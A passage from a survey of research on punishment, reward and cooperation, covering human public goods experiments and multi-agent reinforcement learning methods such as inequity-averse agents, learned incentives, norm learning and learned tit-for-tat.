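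Contributions fell over the first five rounds and did not recover when players could punish. Players' contributions predicted neither the fines they imposed nor the fines they received. Those who had earned less than the others spent more on fines, and this effect was statistically significant in the last two rounds. The evidence that they targeted the richest players is weaker, since higher earners received significantly more punishment in only one round.

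The prizes encouraged players to compete and gave them no reason to contribute, because contributing lowers a player's rank. The experiment therefore shows that people will use fines to hurt rivals if the rewards encourage it, but it does not show that they secretly do this in ordinary public goods games. It also does not prove that players punished only to win, because someone who dislikes having less than others would also punish more when behind.

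### Enforcing a wasteful rule

People can also punish free riders when contributing does the group no good. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that the group gained nothing from contributions. In one version, each token contributed returned a quarter of a token to each of the four members, so contributing only moved money between them. In the other, it returned a fifth of a token to each member, so the group lost 0.2 tokens for every token contributed.

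Players contributed more in both versions when they could fine each other. The average contribution rose from 1.6 tokens a round to 5.6 in the neutral version and from 0.7 to 3.4 in the wasteful one. Over 20 rounds of the wasteful version, the extra contributions cost each player 10.8 tokens, before any losses from fines. Players who contributed more than average imposed most of the punishment, and those who contributed less received most of it. Someone who saw only who fined whom would think the group was enforcing useful cooperation.

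In a survey afterwards, players mostly said they punished for fairness or to raise contributions. Abbink and colleagues then showed other people the rules of the wasteful game and paid them for correctly guessing the most common opinion of each contribution level. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Some also saw records of earlier games with fines, and those who saw more punishment judged free riders more harshly. Punishment may therefore strengthen the belief that the behaviour it enforces is right.

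One explanation, from Fehr and Schmidt's model, is that people dislike having less than others. Someone who contributes 10 tokens more than another player ends up 10 tokens behind, whether the contributions are useful or wasteful. A player who punishes to close this gap has the same reason to punish in both cases. An artificial agent with the same dislike could enforce contributions to a worthless project as readily as to a useful one.

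### Punishing the generous

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, compared how people in 16 cities fined cooperators and free riders in public goods games. According to Kuběna and colleagues, the share of punishment that was antisocial, meaning aimed at cooperators, ranged from 6 per cent in Melbourne to 48 per cent in Muscat. An agent that directed a fifth of its fines at cooperators would be above Melbourne's share and below Muscat's, so there is no single human standard for agents to meet.

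Kuběna and colleagues studied which cooperators people punish. They put 118 people into groups of twelve, three times the usual size, to distinguish the most generous players from those merely above average. Players changed groups every round, so they had little chance to take revenge on a particular person. Overall, people who contributed more received much less punishment, but among the top quarter of contributors, punishment increased with generosity. Players ranked around ninth or tenth of the twelve, counting up from the lowest contributor, were punished least.

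The effect was small, but it appeared in eight of the ten groups. The highest contributors received an average of 0.31 penalty marks, compared with 0.16 for others above the median and about 1.6 across all players. The researchers classed 25 of the 118 players as malicious punishers, and 15 of these fined their group's highest contributor at least once. The malicious players tended to contribute little, and they also fined other low contributors.

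A dislike of inequality cannot explain this, because the most generous player has the least money before any fines. Spite, a preference for others' loss as an end in itself, explains it better. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player with a negative β enjoys being ahead. At a leverage of 3, such a player in a pair will pay to extend a lead if β is below −0.5. At a leverage of 1, paying doesn't extend the lead, so the player has no reason to do it. The experiment with two levels of leverage fits this prediction. When fines took more than they cost, 22 per cent of spending on punishment was antisocial, all of it by free riders. There was no antisocial punishment at a leverage of 1.

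Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out because they would have almost no effect on the equilibria in the games the model covers. Spite also doesn't explain why a free rider would target the most generous player when other free riders have more money. Resentment may play a part. Cooperators impose most of the fines, so a free rider who can't tell who fined them may blame whoever contributed most.

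### What to measure in an agent's punishment

An agent's stated reasons are a poor guide to its motives if people's own explanations are so unreliable. Researchers can instead compare agents with people on four features of their behaviour:

- Whom the agent targets. The simplest measure is the share of its spending on fines that falls on players who contributed at least as much as it did. Researchers should also check whether fines follow wealth instead of contributions, as they might in a competition for rank.
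- Whether punishment tracks severity. People fine a player more for holding back more, but the students' sentences did not change with the chance of detection. An agent that calculates deterrence should respond to both.
- Whether it answers punishment received. Paál and Bereczkei found no link between the fines players received in one round and those they imposed in the next, but players didn't know who had fined them. In experiments where people could respond directly to a fine, they punished fewer cooperators at first and then made up the difference in the second stage.
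- Whether it persists without future gain. Researchers can test this in the last round of a game or among strangers who will not meet again. Many people still punish there, while an agent that cares only about its own payoff should stop once it has learned that fines bring it nothing.

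## Reinforcement learners that can fine or punish each other

Some people arrive at an experiment already angry with free riders, or at least unhappy to earn less than them. A reinforcement learner starts without such feelings, so it will punish only if it learns to from its rewards or if its builder gives it a reason to.

### Why punishing is hard to learn

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, trained their agents by Q-learning, a common method of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

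Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + w × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it now faces, and max Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the best action's value in that situation. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, and w is the weight on the next round, as in repeated games.

The cost of a fine enters r at once, but any benefit comes only after the target changes its behaviour. Suppose a contributor in the four-player public goods game used earlier spends 4 tokens a round on fining a free rider, and earns 8 tokens a round more once the free rider reforms. With w at 0.9, the value Dasgupta and Musolesi used, the fines are worthwhile only if the free rider reforms within about ten rounds. Their agents took far longer. In populations where agents could punish only their own partners, cooperation began to rise sharply after about 350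 episodes of ten rounds each.

Even when the target does reform, the punisher has difficulty learning to link the reform to the fines. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents decided whether to punish based only on what the two players had just done. Once partners become more cooperative, an agent's estimates of future reward rise for both punishing and not punishing, but punishing still carries a cost. The other cooperators also gain as much from the reform as the punisher does, without bearing that cost.

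The agents being fined also have to learn. Early in training, agents act almost at random and fine cooperators as readily as defectors. An agent fined equally whatever it does has no reason to cooperate. Punishers therefore have to learn to single out defectors before defectors can learn anything useful from the fines, but punishers gain nothing from singling them out until defectors have learned.

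Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, distinguish two difficulties. Agents must coordinate as a group, and each must learn to associate a short-term gain with a long-term loss. Removing selfishness helps only with the first. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested RL Punish, a method in which each agent trains a separate network on the whole group's reward to decide whom to punish. These agents had no incentive to leave punishing to others, but they still failed to learn to punish effectively. A language model may start with an advantage, since one trained on collective rewards in *Avalon-M1* (2026) contributed 94 to 97 per cent of its endowment in games with a punishment stage and as little as 31 per cent in games without one.

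### A bonus for punishing defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether reputation and a choice of partners could make punishing worthwhile. Five agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each simulation 20 times. The agents used deep Q-networks, which store estimates in a neural network instead of a table. Each agent had up to three networks, one for choosing a partner, one for playing the game and one for deciding whether to punish.

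Under direct punishment, the two players could punish each other after every round. Under third-party punishment, two agents drawn at random from the rest each decided whether to punish one of the players. A population had direct punishment, third-party punishment or both, and its agents either chose their partners at the start of an episode or were paired at random, which gives six combinations.

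Agents who chose their partners could see everyone's reputation. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. An agent with a good reputation could expect more invitations, and therefore more games.

An agent that punished another lost 10 units of reward, and its target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a bonus of 7 units in one version and 12 in the other. The last column of the table gives the average result of punishing regardless of what the target did, when half the population defects.

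| Bonus | Punishing a defector | Punishing a cooperator | Punishing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 units | −3 | −10 | −6.5 |
| 12 units | +2 | −10 | −4 |

All populations learned to cooperate with the 12-unit bonus, but with the 7-unit bonus none learned to punish and all ended in defection. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner selection are not enough to solve the second-order free-rider problem among such agents.

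The researchers tried only two bonuses, so this narrow test doesn't show whether agents would give up half a unit for the sake of their reputation. Punishers also lost a net 3 units to take 3 from the target, a leverage of 1, while most experiments with people use a leverage of 3. Still, the agents could use reputations, since they learned to prefer cooperative partners in the version with the larger bonus. In the other version, the reputation they stood to gain by punishing was evidently not worth 3 units to them.

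Withholding cooperation did not prevent defection either. In a separate test without punishment or partner selection, agents could see and respond to their partner's reputation and last move, but all of them ended up defecting.

### Most cooperation or most reward

With the larger bonus, the populations that cooperated most were not the ones that earned most.

| Punishment available | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end |
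|---|---|---|
| Direct only | Lowest | Second highest |
| Direct, with partner selection | Slightly higher | Highest |
| Third-party, with or without partner selection | Higher still | Lower |
| Both kinds, with or without partner selection | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

For roughly the first 185 episodes, agents that punished only their partners aimed the smallest share of their punishment at defectors, and they punished more than agents in any other population. Punishing cooperators, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call unjust punishment, discouraged cooperation. But widespread defection also gave the agents many chances to discover the bonus. Around episode 140, they began to punish defectors more often, and they eventually stopped punishing cooperators. Cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. By episode 475, there were few defectors left to punish, and these populations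 punished less than any others.

Third-party punishers chose their targets better from the start, so cooperation spread early, but they never fully stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became scarce before all the agents had learned which agents were worth punishing. When both kinds of punishment were available, agents had twice as many chances in each interaction to mistakenly punish cooperators, and the resulting losses outweighed the gains from additional cooperation.

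Under direct punishment, so little punishment remained at the end that some agents kept defecting, about a tenth of the population when agents could choose partners. Without partner selection, cooperation also fluctuated after about episode 750. Defection would rise, punishment would follow, and defection would fall again. Partner selection smoothed out these swings, but it slightly slowed the spread of cooperation under third-party punishment, perhaps because the agents had more to learn.

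The comparison between the two kinds of punishment is somewhat imperfect because agents in populations with third-party punishment could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, while those with only direct punishment could not. The researchers gave each population the information that had worked best in earlier trials. Showing reputations to agents when they decided whether to punish led to defection under both kinds of punishment. Groups of up to 30 agents behaved much like groups of five.

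### Is a subsidised sanction still costly?

In their 2023 preprint, Dasgupta and Musolesi used the same payoffs as in the journal version, but listed as one of their main results that direct punishment effectively promotes cooperation. The journal version adds the condition "when offering a net reward to just punishers". This condition matters because an agent gains 2 units each time it punishes a defector, and punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff only when the target is a cooperator.

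The 12-unit bonus therefore removes the second-order free-rider problem instead of solving it, because an agent that left punishing to others would miss out on income. The experiment does show that Q-learners can learn which punishment is profitable and that defectors respond to it by cooperating, neither of which happens automatically.

Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the arrangement to legal systems in which an authority defined the offences and private individuals enforced the rules, taking the offender's property as their reward. The comparison isn't exact, because the defector loses 3 units and the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 must come from somewhere else. If an institution paid the bonus, it would spend 12 units for every 3 that a defector lost, a leverage of a quarter. It would also need to know who had defected, information that was always available in the simulation.

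Someone would have to fund these payments, but the populations' total reward includes the bonus without subtracting the payer's loss. Punishing a defector therefore lowers the total by only 1 unit. If the payer's loss were counted, it would lower the total by 13, the same as punishing a cooperator. Agents using direct punishment would still lose the fewest units to punishment at the end of training, because they punished least by then. But their results from early in training, when they punished most, would look considerably worse.

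### When the punisher keeps the fine

A fine that goes from the offender to the punisher needs no outside money. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, built a game around such transfers. In each round, an agent chooses whether to cooperate and may name an action to penalise in its partner. If the partner takes that action, the fine moves from the partner to the agent. If the partner does not, the agent loses nothing.

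In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Dafoe and colleagues' table, a fine of 2 led Q-learners to cooperate fully after about 500 rounds. In a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents, where each agent could fine one randomly matched partner per round, cooperation passed 90 per cent at every group size. Without fines, it stayed low and unstable.

The fines were very large for this game. In the group of 64, an agent gained about 0.97 by not contributing, and the largest fine was 160. Larger fines produced more cooperation. The fines didn't reduce the group's total reward because they only moved reward between agents.

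When punishers profit from the fines they impose, they also have an incentive to fine cooperators. Two agents who cooperate in the two-player game earn 1 each, but either could earn 3 by penalising the other's cooperation. In the group of 64, after the early stage of training, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection. Around ten others cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about four defected and penalised cooperation. These last two groups collected 160 from almost every partner they met, while the other 50 or so had hardly anyone left to fine.

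The 50 would have earned far more by fining cooperators, so it is puzzling that they didn't switch. Schmid and colleagues observe that the two-player game with fines has no stable equilibrium, and suggest that cooperation lasts because the agents experiment less and less as training goes on. The same may be true of the larger game. If so, agents that kept learning after deployment could discover that fining cooperators earns more, and a test that ended with training would not reveal the change.

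None of these agents needed spite to punish cooperators. In a population where half the players defect, an agent that punishes at random directs half its punishment at cooperators, which is a larger share than people in Muscat directed at them in the experiments across 16 cities. The share aimed at cooperators is therefore hard to interpret early in training. Later, it can reflect too little practice with defectors, as in the third-party populations, or a reward for fining anyone.

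### Agents that dislike inequality

Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike having less than others (α) and having more than others (β), and added these losses to the agent's reward during training. They call the two dislikes simplified models of envy and guilt.

The agents played two video-game-like dilemmas in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have picked bare. Agents in both games could fine each other with a beam.

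Agents in such games receive rewards at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single instant would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards count for less and less. An agent that has just picked many apples is ahead for a while, but it loses its lead in these totals if it stops picking.

Standard agents failed in both games. Guilt helped in Cleanup without punishment if enough agents felt it, because a guilty agent that stayed in the apple field while others cleaned soon suffered from being ahead. Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent in five was enough. It fined other agents while they were picking too many apples, so they learned to hold back long before they could have learned it from the loss of the apples.

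Envy also solves the punisher's timing problem. A fine narrows the gap immediately, so an envious agent gets its internal reward without waiting for the target to reform. The 12-unit bonus also rewards the punisher immediately, but the envious agent gets no apples from an outsider. It still gives up part of its actual payoff to punish, so the punishment is costly in the usual sense.

Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup. One likely reason is that an envious agent that leaves to clean earns less than those who stay in the field, which gives it more reason than a selfish agent to avoid cleaning. A builder would therefore have to know which kind of dilemma an agent will face before choosing its preferences.

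These agents do not closely match people either. The strongest results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, while the highest α in Fehr and Schmidt's estimates for people is 4. The agents could also see everyone's smoothed rewards at every moment, information that few agents outside a simulation would have about each other.

### Learning rules from other agents' punishments

Later research looked at how agents learn which behaviour to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents to forage for berries, including a poisonous kind that harmed the eater only after a delay. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), they report that agents did better when eating the poisonous berry was taboo, meaning other agents punished it. The punishment came sooner than the illness, so agents could more easily link it to what they had eaten.

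The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" helped agents learn to punish violations and to comply, and it improved outcomes in the middle stages of learning. They published the work in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

The result makes sense given that Dasgupta and Musolesi's third-party punishers seem to have run out of defectors to practise punishing. A second taboo gives agents more violations to see and punish, so they can learn about enforcement even when few of them eat the poison. Dasgupta and Musolesi's own explanation is that silly rules make a group's norms easier to read, and they note that the rules reduced unjust punishment.

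They also point out that berries were plentiful in this environment, so agents didn't face a social dilemma. Avoiding poison is in the eater's own interest. The experiment therefore shows that an arbitrary rule can make enforcement easier to learn, but not that it helps agents overcome an incentive to free ride. The silly rule also does harm, since agents give up harmless food and punish each other for eating it. Abbink and colleagues found that people will enforce a wasteful rule even when they gain nothing from it, so anyone who trains agents with such a rule might also want a way to remove it afterwards.

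In the experiments above, the environment determined what counted as a violation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents instead learned this from each other. Every agent could see all the punishments in the population, but otherwise learned only from its own experience. Each agent had a classifier that used the record of punishments to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproved of.

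Social norms emerged in populations of these agents, and in some conditions helped them reach outcomes that benefited everyone. The design is practical where agents can't share their rewards or policies but can see who punishes whom. It also avoids a weakness of Hughes and colleagues' agents, which need to know how much everyone earns. But agents that learn what is wrong from what others punish can settle on a harmful norm as easily as a useful one. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to build in the motive to punish, so their agents learned whom to punish but not that punishing was worth what they gave up to do it.

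### Weak fines can be worse than none

If agents do punish, builders still have to decide how large the fines should be. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Defecting gained a player 0.1 per neighbour. Each cooperator had a 20 per cent chance of punishing the defectors next to it, paying c to take p from each one.

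Without punishment, about 47 per cent of players cooperated. When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. When the cost was high, cooperation changed abruptly once the fine passed a threshold. At a cost of 0.4, fines of 0.62 or less reduced cooperation to almost nothing, leaving the population much worse off than with no fines. Fines of 0.63 or more eventually raised cooperation to a high level.

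Weak fines do harm here because only cooperators punish. A player can avoid the cost of punishing by defecting, so punishment acts as a tax on cooperation as well as on defection. Let k be the number of a player's neighbours who cooperate. In a single round, defecting gains 0.4 in total and brings an expected fine of 0.2p from each cooperating neighbour, while cooperating brings an expected cost of 0.2c for each defecting neighbour. Cooperating pays if

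p × k > 2 + c × (4 − k)

At a cost of 0.4, a player surrounded by cooperators should cooperate if the fine is above 0.5. If only two neighbours cooperate, the fine has to be above 1.4. Fines therefore work best where almost everybody already cooperates.

This also explains why the same settings can lead to opposite results. Zhao and colleagues ran simulations with a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, and cooperation declined at first in all of them. In some, the remaining cooperators formed small clusters, which grew, merged and took over the grid. In others, the clusters disappeared and nearly everyone defected for good. Where cooperation spread, players learned to cooperate when at least two players in the neighbourhood, counting themselves, were cooperating, and to defect otherwise.

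Whether agents cooperate also depends on the population's history, an effect known as hysteresis. When the researchers gradually raised the cost of punishing, cooperation survived at costs where it could not have started. When they lowered the cost again, cooperation did not return until the cost was well below the level where it had collapsed. A slight increase in the cost of punishing could therefore end cooperation in a system of agents, and reversing the increase might not restore it.

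No player chose whether to punish, because cooperators did so automatically. The study therefore examines how learners respond to fines, not whether they would learn to impose them.

### Punishing by a fixed rule

Tang and colleagues went further and designed a rule for when to punish and how much. Some earlier work assumed that punishing directly rewards the punisher, which they call "clearly unrealistic". In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, punishers bear the full cost.

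Each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most. The network takes as input what the agent can see and what everyone else is doing, and gives each of the other agent's possible actions a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. Training rewards the network for picking actions by the other agent that lower the first agent's reward, with a bonus for not putting all the probability on one action. The network then stays fixed, and the agent starts learning its own behaviour.

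An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than the probability it would have with all actions equally likely. The strength of the punishment is the action's probability divided by that of the most harmful action. In a public goods game with partial contributions, this rule produced a full fine for contributing nothing, 79 per cent of the full fine for contributing 0.1, 70 per cent for contributing 0.2 and no fine for contributing fully.

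The agent also checks whether its fines are working. It divides time into windows and counts a window as a failure if the target's defections are still common and haven't fallen. The chance that it punishes the next defection equals the share of past windows that weren't failures. After three failures in four windows, for example, that chance is a quarter.

In most of the experiments, a fine cost the punisher as much as it cost the target. In a five-player public goods game, a player gains 0.4 by keeping its contribution, so four punishers can outweigh that gain by each fining it slightly more than 0.1. Tang and colleagues prove that their agents will then learn to contribute. When they varied the fine and its cost separately in simulations of this game, a fine of 0.3 was enough even when it cost the punisher 1.4, but a fine of 0.2 worked only if it cost the punisher no more than 0.4.

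High costs of punishing did so little damage because these agents cannot avoid them. The proof assumes that an agent spends the same amount on punishing whether or not it contributes, so the cost does not affect its decision to contribute. In Zhao and colleagues' model, players could stop paying by defecting, and they did so when fines were weak and expensive.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in four more games. The scores in the table are the group's total reward, before fines and the cost of imposing them, averaged over five runs.

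| Game | Dilemma | Fine | Full method | Random network in place of the predictor | Always punishing defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game, 2 agents | Taking the other's coin earns 1 and costs the other 2 | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift, 4 agents | Clearing snow costs 4 and gives everyone 6 | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt, 4 agents | A stag yields a shared 10 but needs two hunters, a hare yields 1 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
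| Foraging, 12 agents | A forbidden berry earns 4 but permanently cuts the value of common berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The comparison included seven other kinds of learner, all able to punish. Among them were ordinary independent learners, agents that took account of how others learn (LOLA), agents rewarded for influencing others (SI) and agents that mixed their rewards with those of others (D3C). D3C came closest, but did worse than ordinary learners in Foraging. Rewarding agents for punishing can make punishment easy to learn and still ruin the result. Schmid and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary learners in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging because its agents pursued the reward for penalising and neglected the game. In the Coin Game, a method that rewards punishments approved by the group ended with both agents punishing every action and collecting no coins.

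The predictor is the most important part of Tang and colleagues' method. Agents that punished according to a random network left their group with almost nothing in two of the four games. Reducing punishment when it failed made almost no difference to the scores, because agents trained together soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. It did reduce the agents' losses against opponents programmed to always defect.

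The method gets agents to cooperate, but they don't learn to punish, because the rule determines when they do it. An agent that left the rule out would be a second-order free rider, enjoying the same cooperation without giving up reward to punish others. The rule also treats harm to the punisher as evidence of defection. That works in these games, where the actions that hurt one agent most also tend to hurt the group. In a market or a contest, an honest rival can hurt an agent by doing better, and the rule could lead the agent to fine it.

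## Reinforcement learners that reward, reciprocate or withhold cooperation

Reinforcement learners respond to fines, but they seldom learn to impose fines unless a designer rewards them for it or programs the rule. Without fines, agents can respond to defection with the game's ordinary moves, reward others for cooperating, or anticipate how a partner will learn. Most research on these methods uses pairs of agents, where withholding cooperation hurts only the defector.

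Several of the experiments use a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Two cooperators therefore get 1 each and two defectors get 0. Some papers subtract 2 from every payoff, which doesn't change the incentives.

### Cooperating, detecting defection and switching

Several methods build an agent from three parts: a policy for cooperating, a rule for detecting defection, and a policy to switch to after a defection. In the prisoner's dilemma all three are trivial, and tit-for-tat combines them. In a video game, though, no single action counts as defecting. For example, the same step to the left may lead to the agent's own coin or to its partner's.

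Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one. For the cooperative policy, they trained two agents on the sum of both players' rewards. For the selfish policy, they trained each agent on only its own reward, and these agents learned to take whatever they could. An agent can withhold cooperation by switching to the selfish policy, without giving up reward to impose a separate sanction.

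To detect defection, the agent compares its partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each action and measures how much the partner gains by departing from the policy. Once these gains add up to more than a threshold, the agent defects for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, by a safety factor that the builder sets, and then cooperates again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the partner gains 1 from one defection and loses 1 in each round of mutual defection, so with a safety factor of 1.5 the agent would defect for two rounds.

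Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in two games. In Coins, the Coin Game of the previous section, a player who takes the other's coin gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Scoring has the same payoffs in their version of Pong, so two cooperators should just hit the ball back and forth. The table gives average results for Coins.

| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
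|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | +33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only learned tit-for-tat made cooperating the better choice for its partner. The results in Pong followed the same pattern, although the partner gained only 2.5 points by cooperating. Grim trigger did as badly as constant defection because it treated any unexpected action as a defection, even if the partner was only taking a different route to its own coin. Learned tit-for-tat ignored such differences because they didn't change the partner's reward.

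Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish learner against the strategy in Coins. The learner came to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish learners did. Learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. But the method requires a simulator of the game, and the builder has to decide in advance what cooperation means. Later methods let agents learn from play how to respond to each other.

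### No harsher than deterrence needs

Even if a strategy works well, a builder may prefer to deploy a greedier one. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft by Clifton and Riché that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2020, treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game in which each builder submits an algorithm before play begins. The two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither builder could do better by submitting a different one. In Clifton and Riché's design, the builders agree on a measure of welfare, such as the sum of both agents' rewards. Each algorithm learns to maximise this measure and punishes the other for a limited time after detecting that it has deviated.

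Clifton and Riché want punishment to be only severe enough to deter. Once defecting is unprofitable, harsher punishment deters no further and makes mistakes more harmful. Agents will sometimes make mistakes, because they usually have to infer from another agent's actions whether that agent is cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a false alarm leads to two rounds of mutual defection, each player loses 2 points. Permanent punishment would also deter, but if the false alarm comes in round 10 of 100, each player loses about 90.

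Clifton and Riché's agents detect defection with a statistical test. Each agent estimates how the other's policy would have developed if the other had been learning to cooperate, and compares this with the policy that best fits the other's recent actions. It punishes only if the cooperative policy fits those actions clearly worse. In Coins, a cooperative partner that took a different but equally short route could fail the test, so Clifton and Riché kept the policies partly random. They report that the algorithms needed a fair amount of tuning.

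Two such agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and in Coins. When one played an ordinary learner, however, both ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. In Coins the ordinary learner did worse than against another ordinary learner, but the punisher's payoff was also very low. One reason may be that Clifton and Riché trained the punishment policy to minimise the other agent's reward, without regard for the punisher's own. In Coins this policy does more than withhold cooperation and is a form of costly punishment.

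The ordinary learner kept defecting, perhaps because the punishment came in a later episode than the defection, and such learners account for an action's effects only within the same episode. The threat of punishment could still influence the learner's builder, who could foresee the low payoff and submit a cooperative algorithm instead, but only if builders know what others will deploy. Clifton and Riché's proof also assumes that agents can check each other's algorithms exactly and that no early event has permanent effects, which they call unrealistic.

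### Paying others to cooperate

The simplest way to let agents reward each other is to add a "give reward" action and train them as usual. But this has the same timing problem as learning to punish, because the recipient may not change its behaviour until many episodes later.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, trained the payments separately. Each agent has an ordinary policy and an incentive function, a neural network that sets a payment for every other agent based on what the payer observes and what the others do. Training repeats four steps:

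1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the game in the new episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

In the last step, the agent has to work out what a slightly larger payment would have achieved:

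effect of a payment = (its effect on the recipient's new policy) × (that policy's effect on the payer's reward)

The agent calculates the first factor by differentiating through the recipient's learning step. This requires the recipient's policy parameters or an estimate of them based on its behaviour.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in a game called Escape Room. An agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, and groups of agents using the method came close to both. Ordinary learners never cooperated. Ordinary learners with an added "give reward" action sometimes cooperated, but their results varied widely between runs. In Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river while the other picked the apples and rewarded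 the cleaner. Together they collected more than the inequality-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues.

Two agents that could reward each other also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When Yang and colleagues paired one of these agents with an ordinary learner that could not give rewards, the agent rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself. Any reward above 1 makes cooperating worthwhile for the learner. If the reward is just above 1, the agent giving it ends up with about 1, as much as under mutual cooperation, and the learner ends up with about 0, as if both had defected.

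Gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, adds an action that lets an agent give part of its own reward to another. According to Yang and colleagues, it can improve cooperation during some phases of training. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) describes how a gift in Stag Hunt makes hunting together less risky for the recipient. Gifting can also create new equilibria in which an agent behaves well only while it receives gifts.

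Gifts have a leverage of 1, because the giver loses as much as the recipient gains. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that in Yang and colleagues' method, what an agent gives is not subtracted from its own reward. The giver's training only includes a penalty for it. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) adds that gifts in this research are numbers in a reward signal, not resources that the recipient needs for its task.

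### When accepting rewards makes an agent worse off

An agent that learns from rewards given by other agents lets them change what it is trying to achieve. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, measures the harm this can do. It counts an agent as exploited if its total reward, from the game and from other agents, is less than it would have earned as an ordinary learner without rewards from others.

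Chelărescu reduced the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1. With the lower reward, two ordinary learners stayed where they were and earned 0. With Yang and colleagues' method, one agent learned to pull the lever in return for rewards from the other, which left through the door. The second agent eventually stopped giving these rewards, but the first went on pulling the lever at a loss. The second agent's training had favoured this outcome, since it encouraged it to give smaller rewards as long as the first agent's behaviour stayed the same.

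Chelărescu then added an action for refusing payments. This stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning nothing. The game left little room for a fair deal, because the agent at the lever needed at least 1 to break even and the other could give at most 1.1 without a loss. Agents might have a better chance of agreeing on a payment in a game with more to share.

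An agent that transfers reward to another can also end up worse off. In Chelărescu's version of Cleanup, the cleaner ended with about 100 and the apple picker, which transferred reward to it, ended with about −60, while two ordinary learners earned about 5 each. Whenever the picker tried to transfer less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. Yang and colleagues had judged success in Cleanup by the number of apples the group collected, which leaves out transfers and so can't be used to detect such losses. Anyone who builds agents that transfer reward to each other should therefore check each agent's total after transfers, and keep checking after cooperation seems to have settled.

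### Taking a partner's learning into account

An agent can also influence how others learn without giving them rewards, by choosing its moves with their learning in mind, which researchers call opponent shaping. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together, one preferring Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the Stravinsky fan never goes to Bach, and the Bach fan learns by trial and error, the Bach fan never gets any reward for choosing Bach and so learns to choose Stravinsky too.

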